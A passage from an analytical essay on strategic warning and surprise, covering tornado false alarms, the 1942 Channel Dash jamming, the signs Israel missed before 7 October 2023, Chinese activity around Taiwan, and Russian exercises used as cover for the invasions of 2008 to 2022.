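Tornado warnings in the United States provide a larger test of the effect of false alarms under real danger, because most warnings are false and the proportion varies from place to place. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the local false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that no tornado followed. Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio (a typical difference between places) raised expected deaths by between 12 and 29 per cent and injuries by between 14 and 32 per cent. The effect held for ratios measured over different areas and periods.

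Simmons and Sutter's study is the best evidence that false alarms lead to deaths, but it is indirect, because they counted casualties and did not observe whether people had ignored the warning. Surveys that asked people what they did have produced conflicting results. One analysis found that a county's false-alarm ratio predicted whether its residents responded to tornado warnings. A later set of four surveys, with more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states, found that it did not.

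Both studies found that residents' impressions of the false alarm ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the cry-wolf theory, in which people discount warnings because they know how often warnings are wrong. Perhaps people react to the few false alarms they remember, or perhaps places with high ratios share some other feature that the regression missed. People also disagree about what a false alarm is. If a tornado touches down several miles from a resident's house, the forecaster counts the warning as correct, but the resident may remember it as a false alarm.

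The tornado disasters of 2011 made forecasters take false alarms more seriously. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* (2017) reports that almost 80 per cent of warnings in Birmingham, Alabama, were false that year. James Spann, a local television meteorologist, is certain that the false alarms killed people, and the National Weather Service reached a similar conclusion about Joplin, Missouri. Their judgement deserves respect, but the tornadoes that year were exceptionally violent, and a single city cannot show how many people would have died with better warnings. Forecasters can issue fewer false alarms by waiting for stronger evidence, but then they miss more storms and give less notice of the rest.

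### What carries over to intelligence staffs

In most of this research, people had little to go on besides the alarm itself. Ministers and generals who depend on an intelligence service are in much the same position. Analysts are closer to the air traffic controllers, because they can examine the evidence behind the alarm. The events of October 1973 fit this division. Most of Israel's senior specialists expected war, while Dayan and Elazar, after their fruitless alert in May, waited. This is only one case, and analysts can also stop paying attention, as the Americans did to Soviet exercise announcements before 1968. But it suggests that false alarms may do the most damage among the people who have to bear the expense of responding to the next one.

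The search experiments apply to a narrower part of intelligence work. Better searching might help someone going through thousands of intercepts or photographs for the one item that does not belong in an exercise, such as the white crosses on Soviet vehicles in 1968. It would not have helped the Israeli observers, who had seen the boats and guns on the canal but disagreed about what they meant. Laboratory miss rates probably overstate the danger for intelligence staff, who have colleagues and usually some days to correct a first impression.

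However, the tornado figures may understate the risk in war. If false alarms do weaken a defender's response, an attacker can choose to strike when that response is weakest, whereas a tornado's timing does not depend on warnings. The experiments also involve dozens or hundreds of alarms with quick results, but a defence minister may order only one or two large mobilizations in his career. His reluctance to order another is therefore likely to depend on how the last one ended, and the percentage of past alarms that were false is a poor measure of that.

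False alarms appear to do less harm when people understand why the warning was wrong, or regard the response as useful practice. A meteorologist can usually explain why a storm produced no tornado, but an intelligence chief often cannot tell a harmless exercise from an attack that the neighbour postponed or that the alert deterred. It is easier to make the response useful as practice or preparation. The armoured division that Israel formed during its spring alert still existed in October.

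## Cover in daily routine: radar jamming, Gaza and the Taiwan Strait

Conditioning also works with activity other than exercises. Military writers often cite the German jamming of British radar in February 1942 as deliberate conditioning.

### Noise on the radar

In January 1942 the German battlecruisers *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* and the heavy cruiser *Prinz Eugen* lay in the French port of Brest, where British aircraft kept bombing them. Hitler ordered them home through the English Channel. According to *Coastal Warfare*, a chapter of the British official naval history, the Admiralty forecast the move on 2 February, including the escort of destroyers and fighters. But British commanders expected the ships to pass Dover in darkness. Vice-Admiral Otto Ciliax, who commanded the German ships, planned to leave Brest at night and pass Dover around midday.

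Britain therefore had strategic warning, and Ciliax needed to deny it tactical warning for a few hours. Jamming, which means transmitting noise on a radar's frequencies, could blind the coastal stations, but a sudden burst would alert the British. Byford, a Royal Air Force officer, writes in the study *Executive Fuller!* that General Martini, the Luftwaffe's head of communications, avoided this by making the jamming gradually longer and stronger over two weeks. When British watch officers voiced suspicion, colleagues called them "scaremongers".

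On the morning of 12 February, radar showed aircraft north of Le Havre from 8:25, but such plots were common. Jamming began at about 9:20. It had come and gone for some weeks, so nobody attached much importance to it until it became continuous an hour later. *Why 'Scharnhorst' and 'Gneisenau' Escaped* (McMurtrie, 1946), which summarizes the findings of the official Board of Enquiry, puts the delay at about two hours. The Board thought that if officers had understood the jamming earlier, they might have investigated the aircraft and found the ships sooner.

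The evidence that Germany planned the habituation is weaker than the evidence that it happened. Byford says the build-up lasted two weeks, while the Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR* says three days. The history website Ghost Bombers quotes German orders that suggest there was no such plan. On 5 February the naval command in the west advised the Luftwaffe that the British immediately recognized every use of jamming, and asked for the jamming to start abruptly once the ships were off Fécamp. The next day the two services agreed to this for the Dover Straits. The navy's staff would probably have mentioned a programme to dull British attention if they had known of one. The Luftwaffe may have run one without telling them, or the earlier jamming may have been ordinary interference that happened to help.

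The British operators recognized the interference as jamming, as the navy had expected, but they did not treat it as a sign that anything else was about to happen.

The lost hour or two was one failure among several. Radar sets broke down on two of the three aircraft patrols that should have caught the ships overnight, and nobody told the naval command at Dover. Two Spitfire pilots flew over the battlecruisers at 10:42 but reported them only after landing at 11:09 because, according to Byford, they were under strict orders to keep radio silence. Bomber Command had quietly reduced its readiness, so its first aircraft could not leave until three hours after the order. Byford thinks an attack even an hour earlier might have caught *Scharnhorst* stopped in the water after she hit a mine. The Board doubted that the available forces could have crippled the ships even with immediate warning.

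One controller rejected the routine explanation. The new radar above Dover worked on a wavelength that the Germans were not jamming, and it showed something moving north-east at 25 knots. Staff first attributed this to air-sea rescue aircraft. According to the RAF's *Squadron Leader Bill Igoe and the 1942 Channel Dash* (2022), Igoe came on duty, saw that the plots were too fast for a freight convoy and far too slow for aircraft, and concluded that they were the battleships. He knew the ships might sail any day and considered how warships move, while his colleagues had relied on what usually appeared on the screen.

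### Gaza: drills, riots and a captured plan

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist movement that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel that killed about 1,200 people. Its fighters had trained for the attack in public. The BBC's *How Hamas built a force to attack Israel on 7 October* dates the first of four joint drills, called Strong Pillar, to 29 December 2020. Ten other Palestinian factions took part, and Hamas's leader, Ismail Haniyeh, called the drill a "strong message and a sign of unity". The BBC's reporters used published training footage to locate 14 sites in Gaza where the groups had practised attacks, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network. In some of the films fighters overran a mock Israeli tank and dragged away a crewman.

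Hamas held the drill each December until 2023, when it brought it forward by nearly four months. The Los Angeles Times' *Hamas practiced in plain sight* (2023) notes that the new date matched the anniversary of Israel's 2005 withdrawal from Gaza, which gave the change an innocent explanation. A sign at the gate of one mock town carried the name of an Israeli settlement in the West Bank. An analyst quoted in the article saw indications that Hamas wanted Israel to expect raids there, which would make the sign active deception.

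Unlike the Egyptian exercise of 1973, Strong Pillar was over before the attack, so no drill was under way on 6 October 2023 to explain what Israeli intelligence was seeing. But the drills had made rehearsing raids a normal part of Hamas's activity. Israel did not ignore them entirely. VINnews, quoting the BBC, reports that in April 2023 Israeli aircraft bombed the site of the first drill.

The unrest at the border fence affected the defence more directly. Ynetnews' *IDF probe*, on an army inquiry into the fall of the Paga outpost, reports that before October 2023 the army's plans there dealt mostly with disturbances along the fence. Years of real riots had made the troops good at handling them, but they had not trained for a large raid.

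Israel also had Hamas's plan. Military intelligence circulated a version in 2022 under the code name "Jericho Wall". In July 2026 Major General Roni Numa, who heads an inquiry into how the army handled the document, discussed the inquiry's preliminary findings. *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*, an article in the Gaza newspaper Felesteen, cites the Israeli broadcaster Kan as reporting that information arrived in 2016 and 2017 about a plan to break through the Gaza Division's defences, and that there was an updated version in 2019. The senior officers who saw the 2022 document did not know about the earlier ones and took it for something new rather than the latest stage of a plan that had been developing for years.

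This failure is close to the opposite of habituation, because officers who had grown used to the plan would at least have remembered it. If someone had compared the versions, the officers would have seen the plan becoming more detailed while parts of it were being practised in drills.

Wirtz (2024), in *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, argues that the warnings were dismissed mainly out of disbelief in Hamas's ability. In July 2023 an Israeli analyst reported that Hamas was training to carry out at least part of the plan. Soldiers who monitored the border reported that Hamas was studying the fence and rehearsing how to breach it. Senior officers accepted that this was happening, Wirtz writes, but thought Hamas could break through in only a few places and that the army would deal with it. They assumed an alert Israeli army would be in the way, he adds, and never asked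 what Hamas could do if nobody was waiting for it. According to DW, the army found that planners had expected an invasion from up to eight points on the border, whereas Hamas had more than sixty attack routes.

Wirtz also reports that some of these warnings were described to senior commanders as signs of ordinary militant activity. So routine played some part before October, though a smaller one than the low opinion of Hamas.

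### The night of 6 to 7 October

Routine mattered far more on the last night. At about nine in the evening the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, told commanders in the south that phones in Gaza were switching on with Israeli SIM cards, which would let fighters use Israeli networks once they crossed the border. Over the next two and a half hours, according to The Jerusalem Post, intelligence officials reassured the commanders that this had happened many times before.

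*The signs were there* (Ilnai, 2024) reports that the Shin Bet had seen Israeli SIM cards activated in Gaza more than once before the October 2023 attack, including at Passover in 2022, and that it and the army had read the activations as Hamas drills. The agency's own inquiry, summarized by Michigan Public (2025), found that 45 cards were activated gradually from the evening of 5 October until two hours before the attack. Agents discounted them because a similar number had been activated at the same time of year in 2022. The Shin Bet did send out a message that the cards, together with other signs, could point to offensive activity by Hamas.

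The comparison with the previous year was less reassuring than it looked. Published accounts do not establish why the SIM cards were activated in 2022. If Hamas was rehearsing the October 2023 operation that year, or preparing an attack that it called off, a second activation of the same size was a reason to worry.

Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* describes the army's inquiry into that night. Five signs reached military intelligence and Southern Command, including the SIM cards and suspicious movements by Hamas's rocket units. Officials explained each one mainly by pointing to similar incidents in earlier weeks, months and years. They attributed Hamas being on edge to leaks from a cabinet meeting the week before, which had suggested that Israel was thinking of assassinating Hamas leaders.

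Judging signs one at a time can lead a defender to dismiss signs that together justify mobilizing. Suppose the odds of a large attack on any given night are 1 in 1,000, and each sign is only twice as likely before an attack as on a quiet night. One sign raises the odds to 2 in 1,000, which is too low to act on. Five independent signs multiply the original odds by 32, which raises the probability to about 3 per cent, above the 2 per cent at which mobilizing was worthwhile in the earlier example.

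But the signs may have had a common cause, as the Israeli explanation assumed. If Hamas feared assassinations, it might move its rockets and change its phones on the same night, so five signs would count for little more than one. To tell whether Hamas was afraid or preparing to attack, Israel needed to know what ordinary fighters were being told. However, Unit 8200, the army's signals-intelligence unit, had concentrated for years on senior Hamas figures and did not follow lower-ranking commanders. The investigators wrote that dozens of operatives knew the plan on Friday, hundreds by the evening and thousands overnight, and that a captured fighter had phoned his commander to say he was going back for a grenade launcher he had forgotten.

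The usual pattern of unrest also misled commanders. Hamas had organized riots at the fence on Fridays throughout the summer, but Friday 6 October was so quiet that one duty intelligence officer had nothing to put in his report. Commanders were relieved by the calm, and some left the area for the first time in weeks. The calm was as much a departure from the baseline as a sudden increase in unrest would have been, but analysts tend to look for extra activity, and few would raise an alarm because a riot had not happened.

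| What Israel had, or could have had | How officers treated it | Was routine the reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Hamas's attack plan | As an ambition beyond its means | Hardly |
| Drills and practice breaches of the fence | As beyond its means, or ordinary militant activity | Partly |
| Israeli SIM cards switching on | As a repeat of earlier activations | Yes |
| Movements by rocket units | As a repeat, or fear of assassination | Largely |
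| A quiet Friday at the fence | As a welcome rest | Yes, in reverse |
| Fighters' calls and briefings | Unit 8200 did not collect them | No |

Secrecy then made a response harder. Commanders did not tell the soldiers on the border about the signs, because Hamas watched Israeli movements and might have realized how Israel was listening. Raising the alert would have cost little money, but officers thought they might lose a source. The chief of staff and the head of Southern Command did not change the readiness of the Gaza Division's 671 soldiers, and Southern Command planned extra aerial surveillance for the next day. At 4:30 a.m. the head of the Shin Bet briefed his deputies, and a small team went south. The attack began at 6:29. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures* gives the army's count of some 5,500 attackers who came through 114 breaches in the fence.

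The army's investigators concluded that the army could have improved readiness without exposing sources. This is convincing, since a division can wake its soldiers early for many reasons. They also concluded that one authority with the full picture would probably have issued an alert. This is more doubtful, because the officers who spoke that night had shared at least the information about the SIM cards and were reassured.

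It is also unclear how much of the routine Hamas arranged on purpose. In *Blowing off Steam*, an extract from a book on the war, amilburn argues that Hamas's leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, staged the rehearsals openly to feed Israel what it wanted to believe. That is plausible for the films. Wirtz also reports that Hamas, on lines it knew were tapped, talked about not wanting to renew the fighting. There is much less evidence that Hamas switched on SIM cards in earlier years to get Israel used to seeing it happen. It could equally have been checking that the cards worked.

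Most of this evidence comes from institutions investigating themselves. At a conference on 4 October 2026, the army declared its inquiries into the attack finished. The chief of staff also used the conference to honour a warrant officer of Unit 8200 who had warned that Hamas was ready for a large surprise assault, according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026). Israel still had no state commission of inquiry on the third anniversary of the attack. Helm (2026), in *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*, reports that critics fear the delay makes it more likely that evidence will be lost and testimony confused.

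### The Taiwan Strait: a baseline that keeps rising

China claims Taiwan as its territory and has not renounced using force to take it. Since September 2020 Taiwan's defence ministry has published near-daily counts of Chinese military aircraft in its air defence identification zone, an area of airspace beyond its borders where it asks aircraft to identify themselves. The monthly average in those counts rose from about 30 flights in 2020 to 80 in 2021, a little over 140 in both 2022 and 2023, about 255 in 2024 and more than 300 in 2025. By 2024 the ministry was also commonly reporting six or more Chinese warships around the island each day.

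The increase came in steps. In August 2022, the month of China's first big exercise around Taiwan, the island's defence ministry counted more than 400 Chinese military flights, which looked like a crisis. Two years later, months with over 300 were ordinary. For decades, both air forces had also mostly respected the median line, an unofficial boundary down the middle of the strait. Chinese pilots began crossing it more often in 2020 and did so routinely after August 2022.

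China has also held named exercises, usually to punish an act by Taiwan or its friends. The first followed a visit to Taipei by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives.

| Exercise | Dates | Public notice | Most aircraft in a day, by Taiwan's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drills after the Pelosi visit | From 4 August 2022 | About a day and a half | 68 |
| Joint Sword | 8–10 April 2023 | Same day | 91 |
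| Joint Sword-2024A | 23–24 May 2024 | Same day | 62 |
| Joint Sword-2024B | 14 October 2024 | Same day | 153 |
| Strait Thunder-2025A | 1–2 April 2025 | Same day | 76 |
| Justice Mission-2025 | 29–30 December 2025 | Same day | 130 |

The number of aircraft has varied, but China has given shorter notice of every exercise since the first. In December 2024, according to Taiwanese officials, it deployed about 90 naval and coastguard ships from southern Japan to the South China Sea, and it gave the deployment no exercise name. Taiwan raised its alert, and the ships then returned home.

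At first Taiwan sent up fighters to meet nearly every intrusion. In October 2020 the defence minister told parliament that this had cost about 25 billion Taiwan dollars that year (roughly 900 million US dollars). In March 2021 the ministry said that it no longer scrambled aircraft every time and often tracked the intruders with ground-based missile radars instead. Taiwan's air force is much smaller than China's, and daily scrambles would have worn out its aircraft and pilots for little gain. However, Chinese aircraft can now come closer without being met by Taiwanese fighters.

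In 2025 Taiwan began holding what it calls immediate combat readiness drills, in which units practise moving from normal duties to war positions at short notice. Officials said they feared that China might turn training into an exercise and then into war. Units that respond to an alarm get practice even if it proves false.

Admiral Samuel Paparo, the head of American forces in the Pacific, warned in February 2025 that China was close to the point where it could use an exercise to disguise an attack. He said the Chinese manoeuvres were rehearsals. On this view, daily flights and patrols have already put ships and aircraft where an attack would need them, so Taiwan might not learn of one until the first missiles arrived.

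John Culver, a former CIA analyst of the Chinese military, argued in 2022 that preparations for an invasion would be visible months ahead. China would have to carry a very large army across at least 130 kilometres of sea, supply it, and prepare the Chinese economy for sanctions and a long war. China has practised landings with civilian ferries, and in early 2025 special landing barges appeared on a beach in the south of the country. But none of the named exercises has gathered the shipping, troops and supplies needed for a full invasion.

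Both arguments can be right, because they are about different operations. A blockade would need little more than the ships, aircraft and coastguard vessels that already take part in the exercises, and several exercises have openly practised sealing off Taiwan's ports, so there may be almost no warning. An invasion would still require steps that stand out even against today's level of activity.

In the hard case between these two, China could open with missile strikes or a blockade from a posture that looked routine, then assemble its landing force during the fighting. Taiwan would have weeks of warning of the landing but almost none before the war began. Whether Beijing would accept this sequence depends on how it weighs surprise against delay. A surprise strike could catch Taiwan's aircraft on the ground, but the weeks before the landing would give the United States time to bring in forces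 and would expose Chinese ports to attack while the ferries were loading.

The peaceful end of every exercise so far is weak evidence about this choice. Beijing held the exercises in response to a visit, a speech or an inauguration, while it was still building up its ability to land an army. Axelrod's question is what the neighbour would have gained by attacking on that occasion, and for most of these exercises the answer is fairly clearly very little. Taiwan would learn more from exercises held once China has enough ships to land and supply an army, and those may look much like the earlier ones.

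## Cover that was seen through: Russian exercises from 2008 to 2022

Russia invaded a neighbour three times between 2008 and 2022, and each time it held a military exercise first. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Military Exercises* (2021) reports that American, NATO and European officials publicly expressed concern about Zapad-2021, part of a series that Russia holds in its west every four years, because Moscow had disguised attack preparations as exercises before. Western governments were already suspicious of the Russian exercises of 2021, unlike Israel's leaders in 1973, who had been reassured by years of harmless manoeuvres. The cover was still useful to Russia.

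| Exercise | Troops, by the organizers' account | Troops, by outside estimates | What stayed | Part in the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kavkaz-2008, July 2008 | About 8,000 | No reliable count | Units near the Georgian border | Reached South Ossetia quickly in August |
| Snap inspection, from 26 February 2014 | 150,000 | About 40,000 near Ukraine by April | Forces along Ukraine's eastern border | Drew attention away from Crimea |
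| Spring 2021 concentration | Two armies and three airborne formations | 80,000 to 150,000 | Much of the equipment | Gave the later build-up a head start |
| Zapad-2021, 10–16 September | 200,000, with 12,800 in Belarus | More than in 2017, fewer than claimed | Some units and ammunition in Belarus | Left stores and command links in place |
| Allied Resolve, 10–20 February 2022 | No figure given | About 30,000 Russians in Belarus | The Russian force | Advanced on Kyiv |

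### Georgia and Crimea

Russia exercises so often that almost any attack would follow an exercise. Besides the big autumn exercise, which rotates among its military districts, the army has held a growing number of unannounced readiness inspections since 2013. Russian officials said there would be more than 4,800 of them in 2021, most of them small. An exercise before an invasion is therefore weak evidence that the exercise was meant as cover, unless it helped the invasion.

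Kavkaz-2008 helped Russia get troops in place for its war with Georgia. The exercise was held in the North Caucasus in July 2008, while American and Georgian troops held a smaller one in Georgia. It officially ended on 2 August, but some units stayed near the Roki tunnel, the main road through the mountains into South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia. When open war began on the night of 7 August, they were only hours away. An inquiry for the European Union later found that Georgia had started the open fighting by shelling the regional capital, after long provocation. Russia may therefore have kept those units close to respond to a Georgian attack that it expected, or hoped for, rather than to begin a war on a chosen date.

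On 26 February 2014 President Vladimir Putin ordered an inspection of the forces in western and central Russia, and his defence minister denied that it had anything to do with Ukraine. Before dawn the next day, armed men without insignia seized the Crimean parliament. Few of the 150,000 troops in the inspection went near Crimea. The marines, special forces and paratroopers who took the peninsula were already at Russia's leased naval base or came in by air and sea. But the inspection gave Russia a reason to move transport aircraft and airborne units. It also made the new government in Kyiv fear an invasion of the mainland, which was closer to active deception than to cover.

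### Spring 2021

In March and April 2021 Russia massed troops in Crimea and along the Ukrainian border. Moscow described the buildup as part of its regular training and preparation for Zapad-2021. It also called the buildup a "surprise check" and said it was responding to aggressive moves by NATO. Ukrainian sources counted up to 80,000 troops, and the American broadcaster VOA later put the number at up to 150,000.

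A Jamestown Foundation article contrasts this episode with Zapad-2021. Moscow announced Zapad a year ahead and organized press tours, although it kept Western military observers away from the main display. The spring test was larger, but it came without warning or foreign observers, and the Russian press gave it little coverage. An observer who judged Russian activity mainly by the announced exercise would therefore have focused on the smaller one.

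American officials did not accept that the build-up was for training. Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, later said that it was not for "diplomatic effect" and that Putin was clearly considering some kind of military action. President Joe Biden met Putin in Geneva in June, partly to calm the situation, and the White House came away thinking that the crisis was over.

In late April the Russian defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, had ordered the troops home, but he told one army to leave its equipment at a training ground near Voronezh for use in Zapad. Russia thus used the next exercise to explain why equipment from the last one was still there. The Jamestown Foundation's *Allied Resolve 2022* (2022) argues that there was a single build-up, which slowed before Zapad and resumed in the autumn, and that much of what arrived in the spring never left.

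*Russia Goes to War*, written at the Washington think tank CSIS before Zapad-2021, concluded from the spring deployment that Russia could move enough units between military districts within a month to gain the advantage on a front of its choosing. It also cautioned that many large Russian exercises are simply training, signalling or propaganda, and forecast that Zapad-2021 would be all three.

### What was unusual about Zapad-2021

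Belarus, which hosted part of Zapad-2021, declared 12,800 troops on its territory, 2,500 of them Russian. That was just under the 13,000 at which the Vienna Document, a European agreement on military transparency, requires a state to invite observers. The Russian defence ministry claimed 200,000 for the exercise as a whole. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Exercise Zapad 2017 versus Zapad 2021* repeats the 200,000 figure, but Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner (2024) call it grossly inflated in *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021*.

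Russia declared 12,700 troops for Zapad-2017, while Estonian intelligence estimated about 100,000. *Understanding Russia's Great Games*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, cites Western experts who thought the number was 65,000 to 70,000. The total had probably risen by Zapad-2021, but nobody outside Russia knew by how much. Inflating it may have helped Moscow later, because the 70,000 troops that American officials counted near Ukraine in December 2021 looked modest beside the 200,000 Russia had claimed for the exercise in September, though there is no evidence that anyone planned this.

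Size was in any case weak evidence of attack preparations, because large exercises vary in scale. A week after Zapad-2021 ended, the analyst Michael Kofman described the 2017 exercise as smaller than those of 2009 and 2013 (*Zapad 2021*, 2021), so a bigger one could simply have been a return to the usual scale. If exercises had instead grown steadily since 2009, as the Estonian service believed, a bigger one was also to be expected.

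The timing of the deployments for Zapad-2021 was more informative. Clark and Barros (2021), in *Russia's Zapad-2021 Exercise* (Institute for the Study of War), found that Russian units began deploying to Belarus in late July, about six weeks before the main phase. In 2017 they had crossed the border no more than a week before it. Russia had also held dozens of preparatory exercises since March. A longer stay lets an army store more supplies and learn the roads better, and makes it harder for a neighbour to judge when the exercise should end.

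The command arrangements had changed as well. According to RUSI, every Russian military district took part, and the Western district took control of troops from the Central district, as well as reservists and security forces. RUSI says control over so many outside forces had not happened before. An army that expects to fight only a short war on one border has less need to practise this. Russia also sent S-300 air-defence systems and Su-30 fighters to bases in western Belarus, nominally for joint training centres, and Clark and Barros expected the deployment to be permanent.

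Kofman knew that the troops had arrived two months early, but he took it as a sign that the exercise was more scripted than earlier ones, because the units had rehearsed on the ranges where they would perform. He read Zapad as training and as a display of Russia's readiness to defend its interests in Belarus, which was reasonable on the public evidence.

Analysts with access to secret reports were more worried. *Out of the Shadows* (2026), by Frank Leith Jones, a historian writing for the US Army War College, says the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence service, noticed that the exercise was larger than the one in 2020. The agency's director, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, called this a "pretty significant tell". The comparison was loose, because the 2020 exercise, Kavkaz-2020, took place in southern Russia. But staff also told General Mark Milley, the chairman of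 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the mix of forces was unlike that of earlier exercises. He asked for more detail, and after receiving it he decided that the other intelligence agencies needed to discuss the issue.

In mid-October Biden's advisers briefed him using intercepted communications, human sources and satellite images. Russian forces were stockpiling munitions and food where they were stationed. Milley described an attack on several fronts in winter, when frozen ground would favour armour, and the advisers expected two of the forces to converge on Kyiv from the north. The exercise had prompted analysts to look harder, but by this stage it was only a small part of the case, and intelligence about Russian plans persuaded the White House.

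The officials who called Zapad a sign of war did so after the invasion, when the "tell" was easier to see. In early November, Milley said publicly, "We don't know yet" what the renewed Russian movements meant. He may have been guarding secrets or still unsure.

A stronger indicator appeared after the exercise. Gustafson and colleagues write that British officials became concerned when high-profile units that had deployed for Zapad stayed in Belarus with large stocks of ammunition. An announced exercise explains the presence of troops only until its end date. This indicator had produced a false alarm before. After Zapad-2017 the chief of Ukraine's general staff claimed that Russia had left troops in Belarus, but Belarus denied it and no attack came.

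Medical supplies were harder to explain as part of an exercise. American officials followed their distribution and later counted the movement of blood to the border among the key indicators of an attack. Stored red blood cells keep for only about six weeks, and even a large exercise produces few casualties who need them. A commander could move blood as a bluff, but he would have to keep replacing it.

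### Allied Resolve

Russia's last exercise before the invasion looked improvised. On 29 December 2021 Putin told Belarus's leader, Alexander Lukashenko, that their armed forces would hold exercises early in 2022, perhaps in February or March. In *Russia's Military Exercise in Belarus Prepares for War*, Roger McDermott (2022) concludes from the published transcript that the two governments did not set the dates until around mid-January. The Russian General Staff normally takes a year to plan its largest exercises. McDermott thought the late scheduling might reflect a change in the timetable for war.

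Moscow and Minsk divided the exercise into two parts, a readiness check until 9 February and an active phase from 10 to 20 February. The first part mattered more for an attack because it gave Russia several weeks to bring in troops before any manoeuvres began. Up to 200 trains carried them, many from the Far East, and some units travelled as far as 7,000 kilometres. Russia had never before sent Eastern Military District forces to Belarus.

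*Before the Invasion* (2022), an analysis by the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), notes that neither Russia nor Belarus disclosed how many troops were taking part, although both had given misleading figures for Zapad. NATO estimated about 30,000 Russians. Belarus contributed most of its army, which would bring the total to at most 60,000. Russia also told the Baltic states that it was suspending Vienna Document verification visits until 28 February because of COVID-19.

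The Jamestown Foundation described the exercise in early February as *maskirovka*, the Russian term for military deception, and gave several reasons. The units in Belarus included a supply brigade whose wartime job is to sustain a large force in combat, signal troops had linked the field command posts into one network, and the formations were at full strength. Elsewhere around Ukraine, much of what observers had counted was equipment whose crews had not yet arrived, but the battalions in Belarus had come with their soldiers. They therefore needed less additional preparation to attack than most of the other forces. They were also on the shortest route to Kyiv, which is about 100 kilometres from the nearest point on the border.

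The declared locations did not match the deployment either. Moscow named five training ranges and four airfields, mostly in western and central Belarus, but social media posts showed Russian troops spreading well beyond them, and the direct road to Kyiv starts in the south-east of the country. The scenario had also changed since Zapad-2021, in which three fictional Western states attacked Belarus. Allied Resolve added a fourth fictional country, "Dnieprovya", which plainly stood for Ukraine and which the Western states drew into a war with Belarus. PISM took this as a sign that Belarus would now allow operations against Ukraine from its territory.

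Even so, the Jamestown Foundation could not say whether the force in Belarus was there to attack or to draw attention away from the troops massing elsewhere.

### What the cover still achieved

By mid-February 2022, the United States had been publicly rejecting Russia's explanation that its troops were on exercises for weeks, and American and British officials had published intelligence on Russian plans. When Russia announced that some units were going home after their exercises, Lieutenant General Jim Hockenhull, the head of British Defence Intelligence, replied that he had seen no evidence of a withdrawal and that Russia was still adding forces.

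Many European officials did not believe the warning, but few seem to have doubted it because they thought the troops were only there for exercises. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says in a reconstruction published by the Taipei Times (2026) that the allies "were just seized with the conviction that this simply made no sense." French military intelligence had followed the build-up since Zapad and understood its size. It correctly judged that conquering Ukraine would be enormously expensive, and concluded that Putin would choose another option. It changed its mind only on the evening before the attack. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began.

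Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, also thought that Russia was massing troops to threaten Ukraine rather than to invade. The earlier exercises probably did matter in his case. The previous spring, Russia had assembled a similar force, obtained a summit and sent much of its manpower home, which supported the view in January that it was bluffing. Zelensky also had other reasons to play down the danger. The invasion scare was costing the economy billions of dollars, and he feared that panic would drive large numbers of people out of the country before an attack. His commander-in-chief, Valery Zaluzhny, wanted to mobilize faster but met political resistance.

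Ukrainian intelligence expected the main attack in the Donbas, the eastern region where fighting had continued since 2014. It regarded the Russian force north of Kyiv as a diversion because it judged the force too small to surround and take the city, and the ground difficult. Russia did fail to take Kyiv, but the analysts had wrongly inferred that it would not try, much as Israeli analysts had inferred from Egypt's weaknesses that it would not cross the Suez Canal. As a result, Russia outnumbered the defenders north of Kyiv by about twelve to one at the start, according to Gustafson and colleagues, and surprised them at Hostomel airport on the edge of the capital.

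It is uncertain how much of this advantage came from the exercise. The exercise put troops and supplies within reach of Kyiv, with a shorter march than from Russian territory. It also gave the troops a legal reason to be in Belarus, since a state may invite foreign troops to train with its army, and nobody outside Belarus had legal grounds to remove them. While the exercise lasted, governments that wanted to keep negotiating could treat the northern force as something other than an invasion army.

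But Russia did not need an exercise to put troops in Belarus. On 16 February 2022 the Belarusian foreign minister promised that no Russian soldier would remain after the manoeuvres. On 20 February, the day they were due to end, the two governments extended the Russian presence, citing tension in the region. Four days later the troops crossed the border into Ukraine. Lukashenko's invitation mattered more than the reason he gave for it, and the end date was not binding, as in Czechoslovakia in 1968. An openly declared deployment to protect Belarus might have served nearly as well, although it would have been harder to present as temporary.

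The exercise also let Russia delay its final decision. According to current and former officials who spoke to The Intercept (2022), the CIA still believed in January that Putin had not decided to attack, and he made the final decision only just before the invasion. Massicot (2023), however, writes that the CIA director, William Burns, and the American ambassador returned from Moscow in November and told Biden that the Russian leadership had made up its mind. The accounts may differ because Putin intended to go to war before he ordered it. Either way, the exercise gave the troops in Belarus a plausible reason to be there while they waited for the order.

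The dates were the weakest part of the American warning. Officials thought an attack was likely on 20 January, and Biden told allies that one could come on 16 February. No attack came on either day. Russia attacked on 24 February, and in the week before, sceptics could cite both missed dates as reasons to doubt the warning.

### Soldiers who thought they were training

Russia also misled many of its own soldiers. Ukrainian agencies intercepted thousands of their phone calls home. In a New York Times investigation of more than 4,000 of these calls, summarized by the Greek newspaper Proto Thema, dozens of paratroopers and national guardsmen complained that commanders had "fooled" them by saying they were going on a training mission. AP's *'Never saw such hell'*, based on about 2,000 recordings, found that many soldiers learned of their deployment at the last minute and expected Ukrainians to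 welcome them.

Prisoners told similar stories. Fil (2022) interviewed several in a Ukrainian detention centre for *'We were deceived,' Russian POWs in Ukraine say*. According to Business Insider, Ben Wallace, then the British defence secretary, cited anecdotal reports of young soldiers who thought they were on exercises. A prisoner has a motive to say he did not know, because it makes him look less guilty to his captors. The calls are better evidence because the soldiers were talking to wives and mothers. But Ukrainian authorities collected the recordings, and nobody can tell how typical they are.

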